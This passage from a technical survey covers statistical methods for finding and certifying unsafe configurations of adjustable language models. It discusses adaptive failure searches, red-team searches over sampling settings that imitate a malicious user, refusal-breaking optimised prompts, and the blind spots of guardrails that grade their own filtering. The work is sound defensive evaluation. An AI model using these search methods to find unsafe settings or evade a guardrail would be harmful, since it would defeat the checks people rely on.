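| 0.8 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Undecided |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 | −1.4 | Unsafe |
| 1 | 8.8 | 0.7 | −2.5 | Unsafe |

The next test is at 0.65. It will reduce σ there from 0.97 to 0.57 whatever the result, because the formula for σ does not include the measured risks. An evaluator looking for the highest risk would instead test at 1 again, where μ + 1.96σ is largest, and would learn almost nothing about the boundary.

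The multiplier does not have to be 1.96. In *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024) show that the tests cluster around the predicted boundary with a multiplier of 1 and spread out almost evenly with a multiplier of 10. Their version draws a new multiplier at random before each test, with an average of about 1.25. Assuming that the true function behaves like a draw from the Gaussian process, they prove that this version's expected classification error shrinks to zero as tests accumulate, a guarantee that the original rule lacks.

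Some boundary-seeking rules can also get stuck on configurations whose risk is very close to the tolerance. If the true risk is 5.1% and the tolerance is 5%, it takes about 190,000 prompts to reduce the standard error to half the difference. In *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025) avoid this by setting a margin around the tolerance and treating configurations inside it as too close to call. For each configuration, they take the smallest of three probabilities: that its risk is above the tolerance, below it, or outside the margin. When these smallest probabilities add up to 5% or less over the whole list, the evaluator can stop, and all the labels are correct to within the margin with at least 95% probability. This guarantee again depends on the surrogate being right.

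### Does adaptive testing find more failures?

The clearest evidence comes from searches over questions. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, August 2026) studies assistants that answer questions about meetings. Its search uses one language model, GPT-5.2, in several separate roles. The planner chooses which kinds of reasoning to test, such as putting events in order or attributing a remark to the right speaker. The generator writes the questions, and the grader scores the answers without seeing the plan. After each batch of ten questions, the planner adjusts its strategy based on the results.

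The researchers compared six variants of the search on five meeting transcripts, running each three times with a limit of 200 questions, or probes. An answer counted as a failure if it scored 3 or less out of 5 for faithfulness to the transcript or for completeness.

| Variant | Probes that found a failure |
|---|---|
| Full search | 7.1% |
| One question at a time instead of batches | 6.5% |
| No record of which areas the search has covered | 6.2% |
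| Grading for faithfulness only | 5.2% |
| All 200 questions written in advance | 4.5% |
| Random choice of the reasoning to test | 2.9% |

With 200 probes, the full search found about 14 failures and the random variant about six. The two were level at first, but by the fifteenth batch the full search had found 3.5 times as many, as one would expect if the planner was learning. It also used less than half as many tokens per failure. The full search found 1.6 times as many failures as the questions written in advance, which are a better comparison for judging the value of feedback because they did not rely on random choices. The differences between the top three variants could be due to chance. The faithfulness-only variant was bound to find fewer failures because it ignored incomplete answers.

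ProbeLLM, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *PROBELLM*, organises its questions as a tree. It can branch into new topics or write variations on a question that the model has already got wrong. To choose a branch, it adds a bonus for lack of testing to the observed failure rate:

score = failures/tests + β √(ln(tests of the parent)/tests).

With β = 1 and 100 tests of the parent, a branch with one failure in ten tests scores 0.78, and a branch with eight in 40 scores 0.54. The search therefore tries the first branch, even though the second has twice the failure rate.

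Across five benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 38% to 67% for the earlier method AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR, also an earlier method. ProbeLLM's search is designed to concentrate on the model's weaknesses, so these rates don't estimate how often it fails in ordinary use. Variations on a known failure also inflate the count, so the researchers grouped similar failures and found 19 groups for this model, compared with four from the existing benchmarks.

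*ProEval*, by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, applies a Gaussian process to the same problem. It uses other models' results to learn which questions models tend to fail together. Then, among the questions the tested model is likely to fail, it picks the one whose result is most uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 46% to 48% of the general-reasoning questions that ProEval chose from a fixed set, compared with 17.3% of questions chosen at random. For mathematics questions, the figures were 28% to 30% and 7.0%. The advantage was less reliable when a language model wrote new questions. On general reasoning, one adaptive variant found failures 26.0% of the time, compared with 30.3% for unguided generation.

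### Searches over the dials themselves

All three of those studies vary the input but not the model's settings. The closest published search for a worst configuration is a small experiment in *Code Red!* by Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025). To imitate a malicious user, they used the optimisation program Optuna to search for the temperature, top-p, top-k and repetition penalty that would maximise the share of harmful replies to programming requests. Ten steps on each of ten models made little or no difference to that share.

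They conclude that these settings have little effect on harmfulness, but ten steps are too few to support that conclusion for four dials. Ten random configurations have a 35% chance of missing an unsafe region that covers 10% of the space. Optuna's default method also draws its first ten configurations at random, so unless the researchers changed this, the experiment was a small random sample.

In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) used Optuna to search for the safest configuration of a Mistral model. Four optional safety instructions and three filter settings gave 48 configurations. Testing the full grid on 150 prompts per configuration took 7,200 outputs. Optuna ran 24 trials with 30 prompts each, and the best five were then scored on all 150 prompts, for a total of 1,470 outputs. The result was about as good as the best in the full grid.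 The same program could search for the most dangerous configuration if the sign of the score were reversed.

The estimates were very noisy, though, because each trial used only ten prompts for each of three tests. This gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points for a failure rate near 50%. The same classifier filtered and graded the replies, so the search could favour configurations whose harmful replies the classifier failed to recognise.

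*BOReFT* (2026) comes closer to steering. It learns a small continuous space of changes to a language model's internal representations and searches it with Bayesian optimisation. The method beat its baselines at a word-guessing game and at designing molecules. An evaluator could use a similar search to maximise the failure rate, but the paper does not test this.

### When a search finds nothing

As with a grid, a search that finds no unsafe configuration proves nothing about the untested ones without an assumption about how quickly risk can change. In the worked example, that assumption is the length scale. For α = 0.25, the three results give a range whose upper end is 3.3% with ℓ = 0.4, so the evaluator labels that setting safe. With ℓ = 0.1, the same results give an upper end of 12.6%, and three tests can hardly show which length scale is right.

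Jumps in risk are also a problem for the surrogate. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that researchers use Gaussian processes for level-set estimation when the function is at least continuous. In the earlier top-p example, the surrogate would smooth over the jump in risk at a temperature of 0.74 and could give a confident but wrong answer on either side of it.

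### Why the worst result is usually exaggerated

Picking the highest of many noisy risk estimates favours configurations that failed more often by chance. Suppose all 1,250 configurations on the example assistant's grid have a true risk of exactly 2%, and the evaluator sends 50 independent prompts to each. The chance that a given configuration fails at least five times is 0.32%, so about four configurations will show a measured risk of 10% or more, even though they are no worse than the rest. There is also a 45% chance that at least one will show 12% or more.

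In general, when the evaluator tests every configuration,

E[max R̂(c)] ≥ max R(c),

so the highest measured risk overstates the true maximum on average. The exaggeration grows with the number of configurations and shrinks with the number of prompts for each. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which each item gets a single run. One failure anywhere then sets the worst pass rate to zero, whatever the true rates are. If a search tests only some configurations, its highest reading can exaggerate the risk of the one it found while a worse one remains undiscovered.

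The remedy is to retest the configurations that looked worst and discard the results used to select them. The retest needs new prompts as well as new outputs, because a search that reuses the same 50 prompts may find the configuration that handles those 50 worst. Abdulkadir's second round probably included the prompts that had selected the five finalists, which would make their scores look too good. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) separates the search from the estimate. It tries different settings of a dial that makes rare failures more common, chooses one without labelling any outputs, and then draws and labels new outputs at that setting to estimate the failure rate.

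Confirmation requires few additional outputs. The search in the example used 62,500, and testing each of the four suspect configurations on 1,000 fresh prompts would take another 4,000. A configuration with a true risk of 2% would fail about 20 times in 1,000, and one with a true risk of 10% would fail about 100 times. If an evaluator retests a single suspect configuration and sees 100 failures, its risk is at least about 8.5% with 95% confidence. This holds no matter how irregular the original search was.

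## Certifying a finite list of configurations

Retesting a suspect configuration can confirm that it is dangerous. To certify configurations, an evaluator has to show that they are within the tolerance, while keeping the chance of wrongly approving even one of them small. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a general procedure that takes a finished model and a list of configurations and returns those that pass. The certificate covers only listed configurations, not the values between them.

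### Learn then Test

The procedure has four steps:

1. List N configurations before collecting any test results.
2. For each configuration c, start from the hypothesis that it is unsafe, R(c) > τ.
3. Send it n held-out prompts, which played no part in building the model or the list, and count the failures, k. From these, calculate a p-value.
4. Approve every configuration whose p-value is at most δ/N.

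When each output either passes or fails, the p-value is

p(c) = Pr[Bin(n, τ) ≤ k],

where Bin(n, τ) is the number of failures in n outputs that each fail with probability τ. A small p-value means that a configuration exactly at the tolerance would rarely produce so few failures. A riskier one would do so even more rarely.

Dividing δ by N is the Bonferroni correction. Each unsafe configuration passes with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N of them, so the probability that any of them passes is at most δ. The monograph *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) illustrates the need for a correction with 50 independent tests that each have a 1% chance of a false approval, and together have a 39.5% chance of at least one. The correction remains valid when the test results are statistically dependent, so the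 evaluator can send the same prompts to every configuration.

Suppose τ and δ are both 5%. A configuration with no failures in n prompts has a p-value of 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. For the 1,250 configurations on the example assistant's grid, each p-value has to be at most 0.05 ÷ 1,250 = 0.004%, which takes 198 prompts without a failure. The whole grid therefore needs 1,250 × 198 = 247,500 outputs. If the evaluator skipped this correction and sent only 59 prompts to each configuration, and every configuration had a risk just above 5%, about 60 of them would pass.

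In general, the zero-failure rule, with τ as the limit and δ/N in place of δ, gives the number of clean outputs needed per configuration:

n ≥ ln(N/δ) / ln(1/(1 − τ)).

| Configurations on the list | Clean outputs needed for each | Total outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 10 | 104 | 1,040 |
| 125 | 153 | 19,125 |
| 1,250 | 198 | 247,500 |
| 12,500 | 243 | 3,037,500 |

The number of prompts needed per configuration grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so making the list ten times as long adds only about 45 prompts for each configuration. The total number of prompts grows slightly faster than the list, increasing about 12 times when the list goes from 1,250 configurations to 12,500.

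Requiring a perfect record rejects many good configurations. One with a true risk of 1% has only a 14% chance of producing 198 clean outputs in a row. If each configuration is tested on 500 prompts, the corrected test allows up to seven failures and the same configuration passes about 87% of the time, but the test requires 625,000 outputs in total. A configuration that fails either test may still be safe, because failing means only that there was not enough evidence to certify it.

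Some judges give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail. The evaluator can then use the p-value exp(−2n(τ − R̂)²), where R̂ is the average score, provided that R̂ is below τ. This formula requires many more prompts at low risks. A single configuration with a perfect record would need 600 instead of 59. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tighter formula for graded scores and the exact binomial calculation for pass-or-fail results.

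### Choosing among the configurations that pass

The guarantee covers all the approved configurations at once:

Pr(R(c) ≤ τ for every approved c) ≥ 1 − δ.

When no unsafe configuration has passed, the deployer can safely choose from the approved set in any way. It can pick the fastest or the cheapest configuration, even by comparing them on the same test data, or let users choose. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) add in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* that the deployer can switch between approved configurations at random from one request to the next.

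The correction must count every option the deployer might choose based on the data. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) chose between two compressed versions of a model by their cost, and divided the error budget δ between the versions as well as between the thresholds it tested. With only two versions, this extra division made almost no difference.

Some methods give a weaker guarantee, under which a deployer cannot safely choose freely among the approved configurations. Farzaneh and Simeone describe one that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of approved configurations that are unsafe. They applied it to 100 prompt templates for classifying film reviews, with a permitted error rate of 20%, and it approved shorter templates than Learn then Test did. But with a false discovery rate of 10%, two of every 20 approved templates could be unsafe. A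 deployer who always takes the shortest could easily pick an unsafe one, since shorter templates tend to be less reliable.

### Using the error budget more efficiently

Holm's method, from 1979, approves every configuration that the Bonferroni correction approves and sometimes more. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with δ/N, δ/(N − 1), δ/(N − 2) and so on, approving configurations until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Suppose four configurations have p-values of 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 4%, and δ is 5%. The Bonferroni threshold is 1.25% for all four, so only the first passes. Holm's thresholds are 1.25%, 1.67%, 2.5% and 5%, so all four pass. Holm's method needs no additional data and gives the same guarantee.

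Testing in a fixed order removes the need to divide δ. The evaluator ranks the configurations in advance from most to least likely to be safe, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first that does not pass. The procedure can approve an unsafe configuration only if it approves the earliest unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. Five steering strengths tested from weakest to strongest need 59 clean outputs each, compared with 90 under Bonferroni.

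The guarantee holds even if the ranking is wrong, as long as the ranking doesn't depend on the test data. But a bad ranking can prevent the evaluator from approving safe configurations. If a strength of 0.3 does not pass, the evaluator can't go on to approve 0.5, even if 0.5 is perfectly safe. Long sequences are also likely to stop early. If every configuration had a true risk of 0.1% and was tested on 59 prompts of its own, the evaluator would on average approve only about 16 configurations before one produced a failure.

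Angelopoulos and colleagues reduce this problem by starting at several points and dividing δ among them. The example assistant's ten system prompts have no natural order, so the evaluator could run a separate sequence for each prompt. Each configuration would then need 104 clean outputs instead of 198, and a failure under one system prompt would not stop the other nine sequences.

A graph allows the error budget to move between sequences. Each configuration is a node with its own share of δ, and when a configuration passes, its share moves to other nodes along arrows that the evaluator drew in advance. Suppose prompts A and B each begin with 2.5%. If every configuration under A passes, A's 2.5% moves to B. The next configuration under B is then tested at the full 5% and needs 59 clean outputs instead of 72. A configuration that narrowly failed at 2.5% can pass at 5% with the same data. In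 one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments with δ set to 10%, a graph-based method exceeded the permitted risks in 10% of trials, so it used the whole error budget. The Bonferroni correction typically leads to errors much less often than δ allows, so some configurations fail that could have been approved.

Simple corrections can still work well on short lists. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) compared its own method with Learn then Test, which used a Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds for withholding a model's answers. With Learn then Test, the model gave more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons and fewer in six.

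A deployer who needs only one configuration can choose a candidate with one set of prompts and certify it with a second set. The certification takes 59 clean outputs, however many candidates there were. *StepCOPS* (2026) uses this kind of split to choose among language models and temperatures. The method does not help if users will choose the configuration themselves.

#### Stopping early

All of these tests require the evaluator to fix the number of prompts in advance. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an adaptive version of Learn then Test that uses e-values instead of p-values, which lets the evaluator check the results after every batch. An e-value works like a gambler's winnings in a game that cannot be profitable on average if the configuration is unsafe.

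For example, the evaluator can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.04) after each clean output, and multiply it by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 after each failure. If the true risk is 5% or more, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore approve a configuration tested on its own as soon as its score reaches 20. If the list has 1,250 configurations, the threshold is 25,000 for each. With no failures, approving a single configuration takes 73 outputs rather than 59, and each failure takes about 39 clean outputs to offset. But the evaluator can abandon unpromising configurations early and use the remaining outputs to test better ones.

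### Several risks at once

An assistant may have to keep harmful answers below 5% and refusals of innocent requests below 10%. To test both limits, the evaluator calculates a p-value for each risk and uses the larger one. A configuration that breaks a limit can pass only if its p-value for that limit is small, so the larger p-value is valid without dividing δ between the risks.

Controlling one risk can leave another uncontrolled. Farzaneh and Simeone give an example from a wireless network with a limit on average delay for each of two classes of users. Settings chosen to meet the first limit broke the second in 83% of trials, and settings chosen to meet the second broke the first in 87%.

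Pareto Testing, by Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, combines the larger p-value with testing in a fixed order. The evaluator splits the prompts into two sets and uses the first to find the Pareto frontier (the configurations that no other configuration beats on every measure) and rank those configurations by p-value. The evaluator then tests them in that order on the second set, at the full δ. Because the ranking comes from separate data, the guarantee holds even if the frontier is inaccurate.

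The researchers tried this on 6,480 configurations of BERT, an older language model, with three settings that skip parts of the computation. They set a limit on the loss of accuracy and looked for the approved configuration that used the least computation. On all five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing found configurations that used less computation than those found by the other methods with a guarantee.

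Pareto Testing is efficient because it leaves most of the list untested. A developer who wants one good setting loses little by ignoring configurations that are worse in every respect. But if users can reach those configurations, the configurations still need a certificate, which Pareto Testing does not provide.

### Fifty configurations of a serving system

Lee, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) applied Learn then Test to the settings that control how fast a language model runs, in a method they call Redline. Their models generate text in blocks and can fill in several tokens at once. Thresholds set how confident the model must be before it commits to a token, so lower thresholds make it faster but can introduce mistakes. The risk is the probability that the default configuration answers a question correctly and the new one does not.

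The largest list had 50 configurations, which combined five values of one threshold, five of a second and two of a third. The researchers ran each configuration on the same 1,012 mathematics problems, applied Holm's method with δ = 10%, and chose the fastest one that passed. They measured speed as the number of tokens committed each time the model runs, compared with the default. They repeated the selection with shorter lists taken from the same 50.

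| Configurations on the list | Approved at τ = 10% | Speed gain | Approved at τ = 15% | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 33.4% | 6 | 33.4% |
| 25 | 19 | 54.7% | 25 | 72.0% |
| 50 | 36 | 65.4% | 50 | 72.0% |

The longer list was worth using despite the correction it required. At a tolerance of 10%, a test without correction would have chosen a configuration with a speed gain of 68.4%, so the correction reduced the gain by 3.0 points. At 15%, it did not reduce the gain. The list of six could not reach these speeds because it left out the lowest thresholds. At a tolerance of 5%, only the default passed, whatever the length of the list.

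The correction requires a larger margin below the tolerance. With 1,012 prompts and a tolerance of 10%, a configuration tested alone can pass with a measured risk of up to 8.7%. At Holm's strictest step, the limit is 7.8% for a list of eight and 7.3% for a list of 50.

The number of prompts needed depends much more on how close a configuration's true risk is to the tolerance than on how long the list is. Lee and colleagues calculate that a configuration with a true risk of 8% needs 2,066 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing at a tolerance of 10% when the list has eight configurations, and 2,966 when it has 50. If the true risk is 9%, the figures are 8,407 and 12,179. Lengthening the list from eight to 50 therefore adds about 45% to the prompts needed, while halving the distance to the tolerance multiplies them by about four.

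The researchers also measured what happens without these precautions. They repeatedly divided the data for a second model in half, used the first half to choose one of eight configurations, and measured its risk on the second half. With a tolerance of 10%, the risk measured on the second half exceeded this tolerance in 3.4% of splits with Holm's method, 17.5% without a correction, and 64.1% when they accepted any configuration with a measured risk of 10% or less on the first half. Noise in the second half explains some of these cases, but it affects all three methods.

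Testing the configurations in a fixed order would have been a poor choice here. On the second model, one configuration with the strictest threshold was slower than the default, and on 8.4% of all problems it gave a wrong answer where the default gave a right one. An evaluator who assumed that stricter thresholds were safer would have tested this configuration early and might have had to stop testing there.

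The study measured wrong answers to mathematics and programming questions, not harmful behaviour. A safety evaluator could use the same definition of risk by counting requests that the default handles safely and the new configuration does not. The certificate would then limit only the failures that the new configuration adds. If the default fails on 3% of requests and the certificate allows another 5%, the new configuration could fail on 8%.

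### C-SafeGen

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies safety directly. As the model writes a reply, a guardrail model, which is a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text, scores the reply after each completed claim. If the reply does not score as safe enough, the system deletes the claim and writes another. One setting controls how readily it does this. C-SafeGen computes a p-value for each configuration, divides δ among the configurations and returns those that pass.

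The researchers tested two Llama 3.1 models on two collections of harmful requests, adding text to the requests that was optimised to break the models' refusals. With a tolerance of 10%, every configuration they evaluated had a measured risk below the limit. Risk fell consistently as the system became quicker to delete claims, and this kind of pattern makes testing in a fixed order efficient.

The certificate depends heavily on the guardrail, because risk is defined as the guardrail's estimated probability of unsafe content. If the same guardrail both filters and grades the replies, as in Abdulkadir's experiment, the measured risk leaves out any harm the guardrail misses. The certificate then limits the guardrail's score, which may be well below the true rate of harm. Kang and colleagues state their theorems as limits on the risk of an individual reply, but the calculation averages over test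 prompts and supports a limit only on the average risk.

### Assumptions about prompts, judges and users

Learn then Test needs no assumptions about how the model works, but the test prompts must be independent draws from the distribution that the deployed model will receive. If an evaluator writes 66 requests and paraphrases each one twice, the resulting 198 prompts may contain little more information than the original 66. The test conditions must also match those in deployment. Lee and colleagues note that even a change in how the server groups requests requires a new test.

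If the judge catches only 80% of failures, a certified limit of 5% on detected failures allows a true risk of 6.25%, and testing more prompts does not reduce that figure. An evaluator who knew this detection rate could compensate by lowering the limit on detected failures to 4%, which takes 249 clean outputs per configuration on the full grid instead of 198. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the judge's accuracy from human labels, and that accuracy can vary with the subject and the wording of the judge's prompt, as Zhang's experiment with 12 wordings showed. Farzaneh and Simeone cover methods that correct for the judge's errors by combining many automatic labels with a smaller number of trusted ones.

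A further problem with adjustable models is that people may choose the configuration to suit their request. Suppose a configuration fails on 40% of medical questions and 0.5% of everything else, and one prompt in ten is medical. Its average risk is 4.45%, which is within a tolerance of 5%, but if people select it only for medical questions, its risk in use is 40%. The evaluator can guard against this by setting a separate risk limit for medical questions, but this works only for groups of prompts that someone thought to separate.

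Users also learn from the system's behaviour. A phrasing that gets a harmful answer 40% of the time adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk if it makes up 1% of the test prompts. If people share it and it grows to 20% of requests, it adds 8 points and exceeds the 5% limit by itself. The choice of configuration can cause such a shift, since a more permissive setting may attract people who want forbidden answers. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) extends the theory from a fixed distribution to one that depends on the deployed model. Ordinary Learn then Test does not cover this case, and prompts collected before release cannot be used to measure how people will respond to the configuration the deployer eventually chooses.

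## Certifying a continuous range

A certificate for the 1,250 configurations on the example assistant's grid does not cover a steering strength of 0.37, which is not on the grid. To cover the values in between, an evaluator needs a limit on how much the risk can change between a tested configuration and an untested one. That limit can come from an assumption about the risk or from a calculation using the network's weights.

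### What one tested point covers

Take two configurations with the same system prompt, and let the distance between them, d(c, c′), be the change in whichever dial moved most. Suppose the risk changes by at most L per unit of this distance:

|R(c) − R(c′)| ≤ L × d(c, c′).

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If the evaluator has certified a risk of at most r at c, the risk at c′ cannot exceed r + L × d(c, c′). It therefore stays within the tolerance τ whenever

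d(c, c′) ≤ (τ − r)/L.

With L = 0.2, risk can change by at most 20 percentage points over the full range of the dials. If τ is 5% and the certified risk is 3%, each point covers settings up to 0.02 ÷ 0.2 = 0.1 away. The grid values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 then cover everything from 0 to 1, and the 1,250 points cover the whole space. Each point has to pass at 3% instead of 5%, so after dividing δ = 5% among the points, each needs 333 clean outputs. The total is 416,250, compared with 247,500 for certifying the list alone.

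The cost rises quickly with L and with the number of continuous dials:

| Continuous dials | L | Reach | Points | Clean outputs for each | Total outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,250 | 333 | 416,250 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 401 | 4.0 million |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6,250 | 386 | 2.4 million |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 100,000 | 477 | 47.7 million |

Doubling L halves the reach of each point, so three dials need 2³ = 8 times as many points. Adding a dial multiplies the number of points by five when L is 0.2 and by ten when L is 0.4. The ten system prompts have no defined distance between them, so each needs its own grid.

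L has to bound the change in risk when all three dials move at once. If each dial can change the risk by 0.2 per unit on its own, moving all three by one unit can change it by up to 0.6.

The evaluator needs fewer outputs if they test fewer points more strictly. Certifying a risk of 1.67% gives a reach of one sixth, so three values per dial are enough. That makes 270 points with 512 clean outputs each, or 138,240 in total, a third of the original number.

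Under either plan, it is unrealistic to expect no failures at any point, and each point that does not pass leaves part of the range uncovered. If the assistant had a risk of 0.1% everywhere, about 350 of the 1,250 points would produce at least one failure in 333 outputs. With 1,000 outputs per point, or 1.25 million in total, the 3% test allows up to ten failures at each point, and the assistant would almost certainly pass everywhere.

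### Estimating L from test results

The steepest slope between any two tested points is only a lower limit on L, because the risk may change faster somewhere between tested points. In *Mini-Minimax Uncertainty Quantification for Emulators*, Regier and Stark (2013) asked how well anyone could predict a function under the most favourable assumption the data allow, that the function is no rougher than the data require. They applied this analysis to 1,154 runs of a climate model with 21 adjustable parameters. Even the best possible prediction method had a maximum error no smaller than if scientists had run the model only once, at the centre of the parameter space. A grid with only two values per parameter would have needed over two million runs.

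They also derived a minimum number of further runs needed to predict the function to within an error ε everywhere. With p dials, this number grows roughly as 1/εᵖ, so halving the error multiplies the runs needed by about eight for three dials and by about two million for 21.

Their analysis assumes exact measurements, but an evaluator has only noisy estimates of risk. Suppose two configurations 0.01 apart both have a true risk of 2%, and the evaluator sends 1,000 prompts to each. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so noise alone could easily produce an apparent slope of 0.6 per unit. Keslin (2026) covers the noisy case in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*. Unless the evaluator samples every point, the data can give a lower confidence limit for the Lipschitz constant but not an upper one. Keslin proves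 that the lower limit approaches the true value as the number of points grows, which makes it a reasonable estimate, but a certificate needs an upper limit.

Engineers who tune machines face the same problem in safe Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm searches for better settings while trying only those it can show to be safe. The standard algorithm, SafeOpt, needs an upper bound on the RKHS norm, which measures how strongly the unknown function can vary. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that nobody knows how to derive such a bound in practice, and proposes an algorithm that relies on a Lipschitz constant instead. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) responds that the Lipschitz constant is similarly hard to estimate, and estimates the RKHS norm from data with a probabilistic guarantee. Each dial adds a dimension, and according to *Global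 optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017), estimating the Lipschitz constant becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows, whatever the function.

An evaluator can still use test results to reject a proposed L. If two points 0.2 apart have certified risks that differ by at least ten percentage points, L is at least 0.5, and a certificate that assumed L = 0.2 is invalid.

### Dials that can only raise the risk

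An evaluator doesn't need L for a dial if turning it up can never lower the risk, because a test at the top of the range then covers every lower setting, including any sudden jumps. If all three of the assistant's continuous dials behaved this way, ten tests would be enough, one for each system prompt with every dial at 1. At 104 clean outputs each, that makes 1,040 outputs. If only the steering strength behaved this way, the evaluator could fix it at 1 and keep the grid for the other two dials, leaving 250 points to test.

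The theory of steering only partly supports the assumption that the highest strength is the most dangerous. In a simplified language model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of the target concept always rises with steering strength, so the assumption would be sound for a test that counts how often the steered trait appears. Another concept's probability always falls if every word in it has lower log-odds than every word outside it. But if a concept contains neither the words with the highest log-odds nor those with the lowest, its probability approaches zero at both extremes of steering strength and peaks somewhere between them. If the harmful behaviour is a side effect of this kind, the highest strength may not be the most dangerous.

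Experiments also support this. Llama 8B became less safe when Li and Kasneci steered it in either direction, and Cao and colleagues' model was most dangerous in the middle of the range. Raising the temperature can also increase or decrease the risk. As with L, tests can disprove the assumption but not prove it.

### How sharply the risk can change

Some dials have no finite L. When top-p is in use, the risk can jump at a particular temperature, as in the earlier example. No grid is fine enough to cover such a jump, but the evaluator can avoid it by certifying only configurations with top-p and top-k switched off.

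Even when risk varies smoothly with a setting, it can change very quickly. Suppose a reply can open with "Sorry" or "Sure", and "Sure" scores only 0.01 lower. At a temperature of 0 the model never opens with "Sure", but at 0.01 it does 27% of the time. Averaging over many prompts evens out such changes unless many prompts have nearly tied scores.

Hu and colleagues' Gemma merges gained 28 percentage points on ToxiGen over the last tenth of the mixing weight's range, a slope of 2.8 per unit. If the assistant's risk changed that fast, each grid point would reach only 0.007, and the grid would need about 3.4 million of them.

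One steep region can make the bound useless across the whole range. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant L arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. It proposes an average measure of smoothness, which is useful for predicting how well a model will learn, but a certificate that covers every configuration must still allow for the steepest region. An evaluator who knows where that region is can use a fine grid there and a coarse one elsewhere, but needs a separate upper limit on L for each region.

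### Calculating L from the network

Steering adds αv to the activations at one layer, which changes the input to the later layers by αv. If the output of those layers can change by at most K per unit of change in their input, it can change by at most K times the length of v per unit of α. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid K. For example, if each of twelve layers can at most double a change, this K is 4,096.

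This calculation is hard to apply to modern language models. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that standard self-attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant. A modified form has one, but the constant depends on the length of the text.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models with modified attention and limits on their weights. Their 145-million-parameter model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. That bound is a very poor guide to how the network behaves. On one batch of text, the network's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the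 ordinary model. The bound is so large because it is calculated as if every layer amplified a change as much as it could at the same time.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

K is a single number that measures the whole network's maximum sensitivity. Interval bound propagation instead follows one input through the network and calculates the lowest and highest values each activation could take when every weight stays within its stated range.

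Take a network with two weights and the output

f(x) = w₂ × ReLU(w₁x),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let the input be x = 2 and suppose the network passes if its output is at least 0.5. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the output is 1. Now let w₁ be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 and w₂ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6:

1. Multiplying w₁ by 2 gives a value between 1.6 and 2.4.
2. ReLU leaves this range unchanged, because both ends are positive.
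3. Multiplying by w₂ gives an output between 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 and 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44.

The lowest possible output is above 0.5, so the network passes for every pair of weights in the box. The evaluator has covered infinitely many networks without assuming a value for L.

If one parent model has weights (0.8, 0.4) and the other (1.2, 0.6), every blend lies inside the box, so the calculation certifies every mixing weight from 0 to 1 on this input. The box also contains many networks that are not blends, and these can loosen the bound. In the earlier toy example, the network's output was w₁w₂ and the parents were (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output of a blend never exceeds 0.25, but the box around the parents contains (1, 1), so the interval bound is 1. Splitting the range of λ into ten pieces, each with its own smaller box, lowers the bound to 0.3, and a hundred pieces lower it to 0.255.

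Real networks have matrices of weights. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, use a fast formula for these. If the weights have centre W and half-width ΔW, and the activations have centre h and half-width Δh, the product has centre Wh and a half-width of at most

|W|Δh + ΔW|h| + ΔWΔh.

In the example, the last step becomes 1 ± 0.44, or 0.56 to 1.44. This is slightly wider than the exact range, but the formula takes at most about four times the computation of an ordinary run. For a classifier, the evaluator compares the lowest possible score of the right answer with the highest possible score of every other answer. If the right answer's score is still higher, no weights in the box can change the classification of that example.

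#### Bounds that are too wide

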